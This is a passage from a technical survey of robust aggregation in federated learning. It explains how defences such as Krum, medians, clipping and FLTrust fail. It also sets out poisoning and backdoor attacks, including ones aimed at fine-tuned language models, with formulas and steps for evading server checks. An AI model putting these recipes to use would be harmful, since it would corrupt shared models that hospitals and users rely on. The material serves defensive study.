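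The geometric median has no formula, so servers approximate it. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses a version of Weiszfeld's algorithm. The algorithm starts from a guess, weights each update by the inverse of its distance from the guess, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats. *FedSECA* (2024) uses three repetitions in its experiments. If the server starts from the mean of the seven updates, 3.6, three repetitions give 2.28, 1.58 and 1.28, which is close to the exact geometric median, 1.1. But if the attackers send 10,000, three repetitions from the mean only bring the guess down to about 250. The proof applies to the exact geometric median, so the server has to keep going until the guesses settle, or start from a better guess.

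### Bulyan

Rules that compare whole updates have a weakness in large models, because small differences add up over all the weights. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million weights, the Euclidean distance between them is 10. An attacker could copy one honest update, change a single weight by nearly 10, and still be as close to it as the other honest update is.

Bulyan deals with this in two steps. As *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes it, the server first runs Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen update each time, until it has selected $n-2f$ updates. It then takes a trimmed mean of the selected updates, weight by weight. *FedGraM* (2025) describes this second step as averaging the $n-4f$ values closest to the median for each weight. With ten hospitals and one attacker, Bulyan selects eight updates and averages six values for each weight. The second step discards an extreme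 value in one weight, even if the rest of the update looks normal.

The disadvantage is that Bulyan needs at least $4f+3$ clients. It would need 11 to withstand two attackers, so it can't handle the example.

| Rule | Result in the example | Clients needed for $f$ attackers | Most attackers among ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.6 | No number is enough | 0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | More than $2f+2$ | 3 |
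| Multi-Krum, averaging five | 1.04 | More than $2f$ | 4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.1 | More than $2f$ | 4 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 1.1 | More than $2f$ | 4 |
| Geometric median | 1.1 | More than $2f$ | 4 |
| Bulyan | Needs 11 clients | At least $4f+3$ | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues find that Krum, Multi-Krum and both kinds of median work well against crude attacks such as random noise and reversed signs. But they note that Krum and the coordinate-wise median limit only how far the result lies from the honest average, and more careful attacks shift the result within that limit.

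### An unusual hospital looks like an attacker

All these rules treat agreement among clients as evidence of honesty. This is reasonable if the hospitals have similar patients. If one hospital treats mostly children, its honest update may be far from the other nine, and Krum will rarely select it.

Robust rules can do harm even when nobody is attacking. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which almost half the clients send +1 and slightly more than half send −1. The honest average is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return −1. The coordinate-wise median can also discard everybody's contribution. If three hospitals each learn about a different disease and send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median for every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing.

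In an experiment with 20 honest clients and no attackers, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When every client had a similar mix, all the rules reached about 98% accuracy. When the clients had different digits, plain averaging still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. The models trained with these three rules had learned the most common digits and ignored the rest. A consortium that adopted such a rule for safety could end up with a model that fails on rare diseases, even though recognizing them may be why it wanted data from ten hospitals.

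One rule, centred clipping, still performed well in this test, reaching 98.8%. It starts from a guess at the average and pulls in any update that lies further from that guess than a chosen radius, so an unusual hospital keeps some influence. However, its guarantee holds only if at most 10% of clients are malicious, and the right radius depends on how much the honest updates differ, which the server doesn't know.

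### An error that no rule can remove

Even a perfect rule would leave part of the problem unsolved. Suppose nine hospitals send 0 and one sends 1, and the server knows only that at most one of the ten is malicious. If the hospital that sent 1 is the attacker, the right answer is 0. But that hospital could be honest, and the attacker could be one of the nine that sent 0. The right answer would then be the average of one 1 and eight 0s, or about 0.11. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so it can't be right in both cases.

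The same argument works for any $n$ and $f$. It shows that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

a limit that *Fixing by Mixing* and Bareilles and colleagues both state. For ten hospitals it is 0.125 with one attacker and 2 with four.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved the corresponding result for training as a whole. Let $\delta$ be the malicious share of clients, and let $\zeta^2$ limit the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean, which measures how heterogeneous their data is. For any training method, there are cases in which the finished model satisfies

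$$\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2 \ge c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the honest clients' average error and $c$ is a positive constant. *Fixing by Mixing* states the same limit as $\Omega(\tfrac{f}{n} G^2)$, with $G^2$ in place of $\zeta^2$. A gradient of zero would mean that no small change to the weights could reduce the honest clients' error any further. The bound means that training can stop short of that point, and that more rounds won't help. Larger batches don't help either, because the hospitals really do have different patients.

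This worst case applies to a server that has only the updates. An operator that can ask the unusual hospital about its patients, or that has its own representative and correctly labelled X-rays, may be able to tell which of the two situations it is in.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Most rules do much worse than this limit requires. To improve them, Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing. In each round, the server puts the updates into random groups of size $s$, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. In the example with +1 and −1, about half the pairs would contain one of each and average 0, so the rule would often return 0. Since the groups change every round, no honest client is ignored for long.

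In the experiment without attackers, grouping clients in pairs raised accuracy from 89.9% to 93.3% for Krum, from 80.4% to 95.6% for the coordinate-wise median, and from 82.6% to 97.3% for the geometric median. But a single malicious client spoils its whole group. If ten hospitals are paired, three attackers in different pairs can control three of the five groups, a majority, even though they are only three of the ten hospitals.

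*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which uses no random groups. The server replaces every update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the example with two 10s, each honest update becomes 1.04 and each 10 becomes 4.66. Krum and the median then both return 1.04, the exact average of the honest updates.

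The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data. They tried five attacks on each combination, and the table shows the accuracy under the most damaging one for each. Without an attack, accuracy was 98%.

| Rule | On its own | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
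| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Mixing did best with every rule, while bucketing made the geometric median worse. Even the best combination lost 19 percentage points of accuracy on a task that is easy without attackers. The figures somewhat overstate how well all the methods work, because they are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and a server without a good test set wouldn't know when to stop.

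The theory behind mixing is less helpful to small groups than the results suggest. If a rule has robustness factor $\kappa$, adding mixing guarantees a new factor of at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1)$$

Mixing lowers Krum's bound from 6.1 to 0.6 with one attacker among 100 clients, but raises it from 6.75 to 6.9 with one among ten hospitals. The bound may be loose, since mixing clearly helped with four attackers among 17 clients. Even so, a consortium of ten hospitals can't cite the theorem as a reason to use mixing.

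### Which part of the error can training avoid?

Honest updates differ because hospitals have different patients and because each hospital estimates its gradient from a small random batch, which adds noise. Both kinds of difference can make an attacker's update harder to detect.

Work from 2026 separates the two. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, describe heterogeneous data with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. At every stage of training, the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean is at most $G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. The $G$ part can persist however good the model becomes, while the $B$ part shrinks with the overall gradient. They show that a server using a rule with robustness factor $\kappa$ is left with an error of order

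$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa B^2}\left(\sigma^2 + G^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the batch noise. They also prove matching lower bounds, so a cleverer analysis of the same method can't make either term disappear.

Changing the method can remove the noise term, $\sigma^2$. With momentum, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of only the latest one. Random errors from different batches largely cancel, so honest updates move closer together. A better rule for combining a single round's updates cannot replace momentum. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) recounts earlier proofs that methods which ignore which client sent which update fall short, however robust the rule. But momentum leaves the $G^2$ term unchanged, because a children's hospital's gradients still reflect only young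 patients after being averaged over time.

The denominator matters too. As $\kappa B^2$ approaches one, the error grows without limit. Since $\kappa$ can't be smaller than $f/(n-2f)$, the guarantee requires

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

If $B$ is 1, the malicious share must stay below a third, so ten hospitals could withstand three attackers instead of four. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, had already shown that the limit falls below the usual one half when clients' data differ, so an honest majority is necessary but not always sufficient.

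Protecting clients' privacy can add to the unavoidable error. User-level differential privacy limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one client's whole dataset, usually by adding noise during training. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error of methods that must provide this privacy and withstand malicious clients when clients' data differ. Even without attackers, the error is at least proportional to $d/(\varepsilon^2 n^2)$, where $d$ is the number of model parameters, $n$ is the number of clients, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. For the same model and privacy level, this minimum is 10,000 times larger for ten hospitals than for 1,000 phones.

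The error from heterogeneous data vanishes if a single set of weights is ideal for every honest client, because $G$ is then zero. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this typically holds for models with enough weights to fit all the training data, as long as $B$ and the malicious share are small enough. The honest gradients all shrink towards zero as training proceeds, so an attacker whose gradients don't shrink stands out more and more. Large neural networks may come close to meeting this condition. It is less plausible if radiologists at two hospitals give different diagnoses for nearly identical X-rays, because a model can then match both hospitals' diagnoses only by memorising individual images.

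## Model poisoning that stays within honest variation

The more honest updates differ, the further a malicious minority can move the result of a robust rule without sending unusual updates. In the previous section's example, five honest clients sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a single weight, and two malicious clients both sent 10. Krum returned 1.0, close to the honest average of 1.04. If the malicious clients both send 0.9 instead, they form the tightest group with the honest client at 0.9, and Krum returns 0.9. If they both send 0.8, Krum returns 1.0 again, so the attackers do best with a value that an honest client might have sent.

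An error of 0.14 in one round matters little, but attackers can push in the same direction every round, while the random differences between honest updates partly cancel. Suppose the honest average is typically off by 0.1 per round, in random directions. After $T$ rounds these errors add up to about $0.1\sqrt{T}$, whereas a constant push of 0.02 adds up to $0.02\,T$. The push is a fifth as large as the noise after one round, equal to it after 25 and twice as large after 100. Once the weights have drifted, honest clients' gradients point back towards a better model. The drift tends to stop when these gradients balance the push, but the model may be much less accurate by then.

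### Three ways to use the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg turned this idea into a simple recipe in *A Little Is Enough*. For each weight $i$, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the honest updates, and all of them send $\mu_i - z\sigma_i$. Zhang and colleagues give the formula for the largest $z$ that should escape notice:

$$z_{\max} = \max\left\{ z : \Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n-f} \right\}$$

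Here $n$ is the number of clients, $f$ is the number of malicious ones, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, the fraction is 24/26, or 0.923, so $z$ is about 1.43.

The formula comes from counting how many honest clients the attackers need to form a majority. A majority of 50 is 26, so the 24 attackers need two honest clients whose values are even more extreme than theirs. About 8% of a normal distribution, or about two of the 26 honest clients, lies more than 1.43 standard deviations below the mean, so the attackers submit the value at that point. When the server sorts the values, the two honest clients come first and the attackers fill places 3 to 26. The median lies between places 25 and 26, so it equals the attackers' value. This moves the median by 1.43 standard deviations,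 whereas the plain average would have moved by only 0.68.

This attack works best when the attackers are close to a majority. With ten malicious clients among 50, $z$ drops to 0.25, and with one among ten hospitals it is negative, so the formula is no use to a lone hospital. The attackers need to know the means and standard deviations of the honest updates, but not the aggregation rule. If their data resembles everyone else's, they can estimate those statistics from the updates their own clients would have sent honestly.

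Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tailored their attack to a rule that the attackers know. Against Krum, it works as follows:

1. The attackers first train honestly and average their models, to estimate whether each weight would rise or fall without an attack. They record this as $s_i = +1$ or $-1$ (or 0 for no change).
2. They build a malicious model by moving every weight the opposite way from the current shared model, $w_i = w_i^{\text{global}} - \lambda s_i$.
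3. They run Krum themselves on the models they have and search for a value of $\lambda$ at which it selects the malicious one.
4. If the search fails, they add more copies of the malicious model and try again. Near-identical copies count as each other's neighbours, which lowers their Krum scores.

The attackers must share their data, models and updates with one another. If they don't know the server's rule, they have to guess one. The search is also slow. Zhang and colleagues found that training with this attack took 97 times as long as normal training.

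Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, removed the need to know the rule. Their attackers start from the honest average $\bar g$ and move a distance set by $\gamma$ in a harmful direction $p$, for example directly against $\bar g$, so the malicious update is $g_m = \bar g + \gamma p$. They then make $\gamma$ as large as one of two limits allows:

$$\text{Min-Max:}\quad \max_i \lVert g_m - g_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

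$$\text{Min-Sum:}\quad \sum_i \lVert g_m - g_i \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

Min-Max requires the malicious update to be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the example, those two are 0.3 apart, so the attackers can submit an update as low as 0.9. Min-Sum instead limits the malicious update's total squared distance to the honest updates, which allows a value as low as 0.88.

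A little algebra shows that Min-Sum allows a malicious update to be as far from the honest average as the most distant honest update is. In a large model, this distance can be much larger than the honest average itself. Suppose the honest average has length 5, and each honest update lies 10 away from it because of small random differences in a million weights. Those differences point in many directions and largely cancel when the server averages them, but the attackers can move the full distance of 10 in one direction. They can therefore send the exact reverse of the honest average, $-\bar g$, which is 10 away from $\bar g$.

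Both versions require the honest updates, or a good estimate of them from the attackers' own clients.

### Why memory across rounds helps

A server that judges each round separately can't tell a small deliberate push from ordinary noise. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) responds to such attacks by combining momentum with centred clipping, using the previous round's result as the starting guess for clipping.

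In round $t$, client $i$ sends $m_i^t = \beta m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_i^t$, where $g_i^t$ is its latest gradient. If $\beta = 0.9$ and the random errors in the gradients are independent from round to round, this averaging eventually reduces their standard deviation to about 23% of its original size. An attacker who stays 1.43 standard deviations from the mean can then shift a weight by only about a third of the original standard deviation. A larger shift would be easier to spot because honest clients' messages now vary less.

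The server then computes

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i^t - v_{t-1})\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i^t - v_{t-1}\rVert}\right)$$

where $v_{t-1}$ is the previous result and $\tau$ is the clipping radius. If the previous result was 1.0 and the radius is 0.2, a client that sends 10 counts as if it had sent 1.2. No client can contribute more than $\tau/n$ to the movement in one round. Clipping doesn't catch an attacker who stays inside the radius, but the server can choose a smaller radius once momentum has drawn the honest updates together.

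This defence suits hospitals better than phones, because a phone that takes part only once has no past updates to average. An attacker among the hospitals can still hide in the differences between patient groups, which momentum doesn't remove.

### How the attacks compare

Researchers who propose an attack or a defence usually choose the conditions they test it under. Zhang and colleagues' *SoK* survey includes a benchmark, FLPoison, that runs 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits). In one set of tests, 24 of the 50 clients were malicious, and each client sent a single gradient per round. The table shows the model's accuracy, averaged over the defences, for data spread evenly and unevenly among the clients.

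| Attack | MNIST, even | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% | 74.7% | 63.0% |
| Random noise | 58.0% | 66.2% | 52.1% | 42.8% |
| Reversed sign | 51.5% | 42.3% | 57.8% | 44.9% |
| A Little Is Enough | 88.7% | 31.6% | 74.4% | 57.7% |
| Fang | 67.6% | 45.9% | 53.3% | 29.1% |
| Min-Max | 87.2% | 27.6% | 67.1% | 49.9% |
| Min-Sum | 87.9% | 26.0% | 66.8% | 50.6% |

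The MNIST results fit the theory well. A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points when the data was even and by more than 60 when it was uneven. Random noise, which doesn't rely on hiding among honest updates, did less damage when the data was uneven.

On CIFAR-10, however, random noise did more damage than any of these three attacks. One reason is that the averages include defences that handle large outliers poorly, so the result doesn't mean that noise would beat a careful attack when the defence is the median. Zhang and colleagues also find that the formula for $z$ gave values too small to do much harm on CIFAR-10, and that an attacker would have to tune $z$ by hand. The conditions were also severe for the defences, since Krum's guarantee against 24 attackers requires more than 50 clients and so didn't apply here.

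Centred clipping did little better than plain averaging. Across all the model poisoning tests, including a second set with four malicious clients among 20, it averaged 66.8% on MNIST and 61.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.4% and 57.2% for plain averaging. In both sets, the share of attackers was far above the 10% that centred clipping's guarantee allows. The coordinate-wise median did better, at 72.5% and 68.8%.

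FLTrust was the best defence, at 92.0% and 72.0%. Its server trains on a small clean dataset and compares each client's update with its own. It ignores updates that point away from its own, gives more weight to those that point the same way, and rescales all of them to the same length. FLTrust can therefore reject an update even if most clients send similar ones, but this works only if the server's data represents what the model should learn.

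### Attackers who don't communicate

The three attacks from 2019 to 2021 work best when malicious clients pool their information and send matching updates. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) consider such coordination impractical among thousands of infected phones, because the traffic between them could reveal the attack. In their attack, each malicious client uses only its own data and the shared models it has received.

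The client first computes an honest update. It then moves the update a distance $\mu$ in a harmful direction, which in the stronger version is directly opposite to the update itself. It can't measure how much honest updates differ, so it estimates a plausible distance from how much the shared model has changed between rounds. For each weight $j$ it computes

$$s_j = \text{med}_j + \lambda \cdot \text{mad}_j$$

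where $\text{med}_j$ is the median of the past changes and $\text{mad}_j$ is their median distance from that median. The length of the vector $s$ is $\mu$. If a weight has changed by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the median is 0.02 and the median distance from it is 0.01. With $\lambda = 4$, the value in the experiments, $s_j$ is 0.06, slightly more than the largest change so far.

The attackers don't need to communicate because they all run the same program. If their data is similar, their honest updates point in similar directions, and so do their reversed updates.

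In one experiment, 50 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and 20% of them were malicious. The table shows how much each attack reduced accuracy, in percentage points.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | XFED | Fang | Min-Max | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5% | 76.5 | 72.2 | 22.1 | 38.9 |
| Median | 82.4% | 26.1 | 34.6 | 20.5 | 18.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 51.2 | 52.4 | 16.0 | 38.6 |
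| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 21.9 | 12.6 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| FLAME (a backdoor defence) | 84.3% | 67.5 | not tested | 28.4 | 62.2 |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.8 | not tested | 7.7 | 8.7 |

XFED reduced models trained with plain averaging to random guessing and did about as much damage as attacks that have more information. On MNIST, the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum kept the loss of accuracy to between 12 and 15 points, so Mouri and colleagues go too far in claiming that no defence except FLTrust can effectively mitigate XFED. FLAME and several other newer defences did much worse on MNIST, and Mouri and colleagues report that 5% malicious clients were enough to break them.

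FLTrust's accuracy on a dataset of customer purchases fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the server's dataset had a more lopsided mix of classes. A university that tested hospitals' updates against X-rays from its own student clinic could have a similar problem.

In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues describe a more direct attack, which aims at the edge of what the server accepts. They distinguish defences with a hard boundary, such as Multi-Krum, which exclude any update outside it, from defences with a softer boundary, which only give suspicious updates less weight. The attacker treats the previous round's global update as the centre of the accepted region. From the updates of the clients it controls, it picks one at a chosen angle from the centre or, against a soft defence, one that would still receive a chosen weight. It then changes the signs of some entries and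 submits the result.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with 1,000 clients, 10% of which took part in each of 2,000 rounds. On CIFAR-10, the model's error rate reached 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes, when the defence was the trimmed mean, the geometric median or Bulyan. It was 84% with the median and 46% with Multi-Krum. FLAME held it to 18%, although it had failed badly against XFED, so a defence's success against one attack is a poor guide to how it will do against another. The paper says only that the attacker controls fewer than half the clients, so these figures don't show how few the attack needs.

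Private text also differs a great deal between clients, and this variation can hide a malicious update. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to sort news articles, with two malicious clients among six. The attackers wanted the model to label business articles containing financial words as sports. They collected honest updates, trained a neural network on the similarities between them, and used it to generate malicious updates with a similar pattern. After 20 rounds, the model mislabelled 60% of the targeted articles as sports, while its overall accuracy remained around 83%. The server checked the direction of each update but never flagged the attackers. The experiment shows that the approach can work, but it included only six clients and one type of defence, and the attack depends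 on obtaining other clients' updates.

### Two ordinary matrices with a harmful product

Federated fine-tuning of language models can give attackers another way to avoid detection. A LoRA adapter represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = AB$. With a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank-16 adapter, a client sends about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems whose server checks and averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately. Only the product affects the model, but the server never checks the product of each client's two matrices.

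For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, and honest clients send either $A = 0.5$ and $B = 2$, or $A = 2$ and $B = 0.5$, so every honest product is 1. A malicious client sends $A = 2$ and $B = 2$. Both values also occur among honest clients, so both pass, but their product is 4.

Averaging the matrices separately also gives attackers more influence than their numbers suggest. If a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious, the product of the two averages is

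$$(1-\alpha)^2 A_h B_h + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(A_h B_m + A_m B_h\right) + \alpha^2 A_m B_m$$

where $h$ marks the honest clients' average and $m$ the malicious clients' average. With two malicious clients among ten, the coefficients of the terms containing at least one malicious matrix add up to 0.36, although the attackers are only 20% of the clients.

Dong and colleagues call their attack Gradient Assembly Poisoning. The attacker first fine-tunes an adapter privately on wrong answers to get a target for each matrix. In every round, it submits matrices that pull the two averages towards these targets. It estimates from the server's broadcasts how far honest matrices move between rounds and how far they lie from their mean, and it keeps each matrix it submits within both limits.

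They tested the attack on five language models with two malicious clients among ten. The share of responses with explicitly malicious content rose from 1.4% to 6.6% for LLaMA-7B, from 0.3% to 5.6% for ChatGLM-6B, and from 3.1% to 5.1% for LLaMA-33B. ChatGLM-6B also made more than three times as many grammatical errors. The increase of over 800% in factual errors highlighted in the paper refers to one group of topics on LLaMA-7B, where the rate rose from 0.8% to 7.6%. The paper also reports that LLaMA-13B's answers became less similar to the reference answers, but its table shows the similarity score rising from 0.77 to 0.83. The attack clearly changed some models' behaviour, but the effect was uneven and usually modest.

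The server could close this gap by checking the products. It can calculate the distance between two products from 16-by-16 matrices, without building the large ones. An attacker would then also have to keep $AB$ close to the honest products, which rules out a pair like 2 and 2 in the example. But the honest products also differ from one another, so a Min-Max attacker could apply the same distance limit to the products.

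## Backdoors: how a client plants hidden behaviour in the shared model

Most of the attacks in the previous section make the shared model less accurate, so an operator with a good test set may notice them. A backdoor avoids detection this way because it changes the model's output only on inputs the attacker has chosen. If one of the ten hospitals teaches the model to report "healthy" on X-rays with a small mark in the corner, and no test image has the mark, the model will pass its tests and go into use.

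Unlike an untargeted attacker, who wants training to fail, a backdoor attacker wants it to succeed, because nobody will deploy a bad model. Researchers therefore report both the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which should stay about the same, and the attack success rate, which is the share of backdoor inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

### Triggers and adversarial examples

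The mark in the corner is an artificial trigger, because somebody has to add it to the image. A semantic trigger can appear in an unaltered input. In the first work on backdoors in federated learning, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label green cars as birds, and made a keyboard model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Anyone who types that phrase gets the attacker's word, which could also be a brand name or an insult.

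Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an existing model misclassifies them. An adversarial example exploits the boundaries between classes that the model has already learned, while a backdoor attack moves those boundaries during training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider artificial triggers strictly weaker than adversarial examples, since an attacker who can alter the image anyway doesn't need to poison the model first. This seems too strong, because a fixed mark works on many images without further calculation. Their case for semantic triggers is better. To make cars read a certain advertisement as a stop sign, an attacker using adversarial examples would have to alter hundreds of billboards, whereas a backdoor would work without changing them.

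It also matters how often honest clients see inputs like the trigger. Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, distinguishes three cases:

- Common inputs: honest clients have many correctly labelled examples. Making the model label dogs as trucks is a case of this, and is the same as label flipping.
- Rare inputs: honest clients have few or no examples, although the model would normally get them right. Neves uses planes in Southwest Airlines colours, which the attacker wants the model to label as trucks.
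- Inputs from an unseen class: no honest client has any images of this kind, and the model has no label for them. Neves trains a model without camels and has the attacker teach it that camels are clouds.

### Model replacement

If a malicious hospital only trains on marked X-rays, averaging divides the effect by ten, and later rounds may erase what remains. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, model replacement, makes the update large enough to survive the averaging. They write the averaging rule as

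$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i \in S_t} \Delta_i$$

where $n$ is now the total number of clients, including those the server didn't select, and $\eta$ is a learning rate that the server sets. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ and submits

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - w_t)$$

The factor $n/\eta$ cancels the server's $\eta/n$, which leaves

$$w_{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_i$$

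Late in training, the honest updates largely cancel each other out, so the new shared model is almost exactly $X$.

Suppose ten clients all take part and count equally, so that $\eta/n$ is 1/10. One weight is currently 2 in the shared model and 5 in the attacker's model. The attacker submits 10 × (5 − 2) = 30. If the nine honest updates sum to 0.3, the new weight is 2 + 30.3/10 = 5.03. Without the scaling, the attacker would submit 3, and the new weight would be 2.33.

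This is close to the construction in Blanchard and colleagues' proof that one client can choose the result of any fixed average. Here the attacker controls the result a little less precisely but doesn't need to know the other updates. It doesn't even need to know $n$ or $\eta$, because it can raise the factor each time the server selects it and test the backdoor on the next shared model it receives. Even a factor that is somewhat too small often works. With a factor of 5, the weight in the example moves to 3.53, about halfway.

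The attacker produces $X$ by training the current shared model on a mix of ordinary and backdoor examples, which teaches the model to treat the two differently. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, 20 of the 64 images in each batch were backdoor examples. The attacker also used a lower learning rate than honest clients, which kept $X$ close to the shared model.

The attack was tested on two tasks. In one, 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the server selected ten per round. In the other, 83,293 Reddit users, each counted as a client, trained a model to predict the next word, and the server selected 100 per round. In both, after the server selected one malicious client in one round, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time and ordinary accuracy was unaffected. Data poisoning without scaling failed under the same conditions. A single update could also plant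 ten word-prediction backdoors at once, each with a success rate of at least 90%.

In a second set of tests, the attacker controlled a share of the clients and waited for the server to select them. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. In word prediction, eight malicious clients among about 80,000 were enough for an average success rate of 50%. According to the paper's introduction, data poisoning needed 400 clients to match this, but the figure in the results section is 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000. Model replacement therefore needed either 50 or 250 times fewer clients, depending on which figure is right.

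These results are from 2018, and the test server accepted updates scaled up a hundredfold. A limit on the length of updates blocks the simplest version of the attack. The image results also rest on little data, since the researchers measured success on rotated and cropped copies of only three held-out photographs per trigger. Still, if the server averages whatever it receives, a client selected for just one round can plant a backdoor.

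### Hiding the backdoor from the server

A server that looks at individual updates could easily notice one that is a hundred times too large. Bagdasaryan and colleagues respond by making a normal appearance part of the training objective. The attacker minimises

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{ano}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on the mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, and $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures whatever the server is expected to check, such as the distance from the current shared model. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the update look more ordinary, usually at the cost of a weaker backdoor. The attacker has to know the server's check, or guess it well.

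If the server checks only the length of updates, the attacker can simply train $X$ without any penalty and then scale the update up to the limit. For example, if the unscaled update has length 0.5 and the server accepts lengths up to 10, the attacker can multiply the update by 20. If complete replacement would take a factor of 100, this moves the shared model a fifth of the way towards $X$.

Attackers therefore benefit from choosing a backdoor that requires only a small change to the model. The change is smallest when an unusual phrase leads to a common word. For "pasta from Astoria is delicious", the scaled update had a length of 53.3. The length rose to 89.5 with the rarer last word "palatable" and fell to 37.3 with the more common "amazing". Keeping "delicious" but replacing "is" with the less common "tastes" reduced it to 26.7.

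*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studies a single malicious client that tries to make the model misclassify a few chosen inputs with high confidence. This client also enlarges its update. To avoid detection, it alternates between training on the attack and training on the ordinary task, instead of adding the two objectives. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the model soon forgets a backdoor planted this way, so the attacker has to take part in every round. A hospital would do that anyway.

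Krum can make a backdoor attack easier. It adopts one client's update in full, so the attacker doesn't need to scale up the malicious update and only has to get it selected. This is not difficult late in training, when honest updates are mostly noise around a common centre. In the earlier example, every honest update lies 10 away from the honest average. In a model with a million weights, the random differences from that average are nearly perpendicular to one another, so two honest updates are about $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2}$, or 14, apart. An update at the centre is 10 away from each of them. If the attacker starts at the centre and adds a backdoor by moving a distance $b$ in a direction perpendicular to those differences, the squared distance to each honest update is $100 + b^2$, compared with 200 between two honest updates. Krum will select the malicious update over the honest ones as long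 as $b$ is less than 10.

The attacker can't see the centre, but the current shared model approximates it well once training has nearly converged. In a simulated round with 1,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum was very likely to choose the attacker's model even if the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of the participants. This is compatible with Krum's guarantee, which doesn't apply when the true gradient is small compared with the noise. Neves later tested Krum with three malicious clients among the ten in each round, and all three kinds of backdoor succeeded more than 94% of the time. The coordinate-wise median protects against model replacement, but it reduced the accuracy of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction model from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

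### Why backdoors fade

After the attacker stops, the backdoor usually weakens as honest clients keep training the model. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Some honest clients may have inputs similar to the trigger, and their updates teach the model the correct answer. Even if none do, honest training can change the weights that the backdoor depends on.

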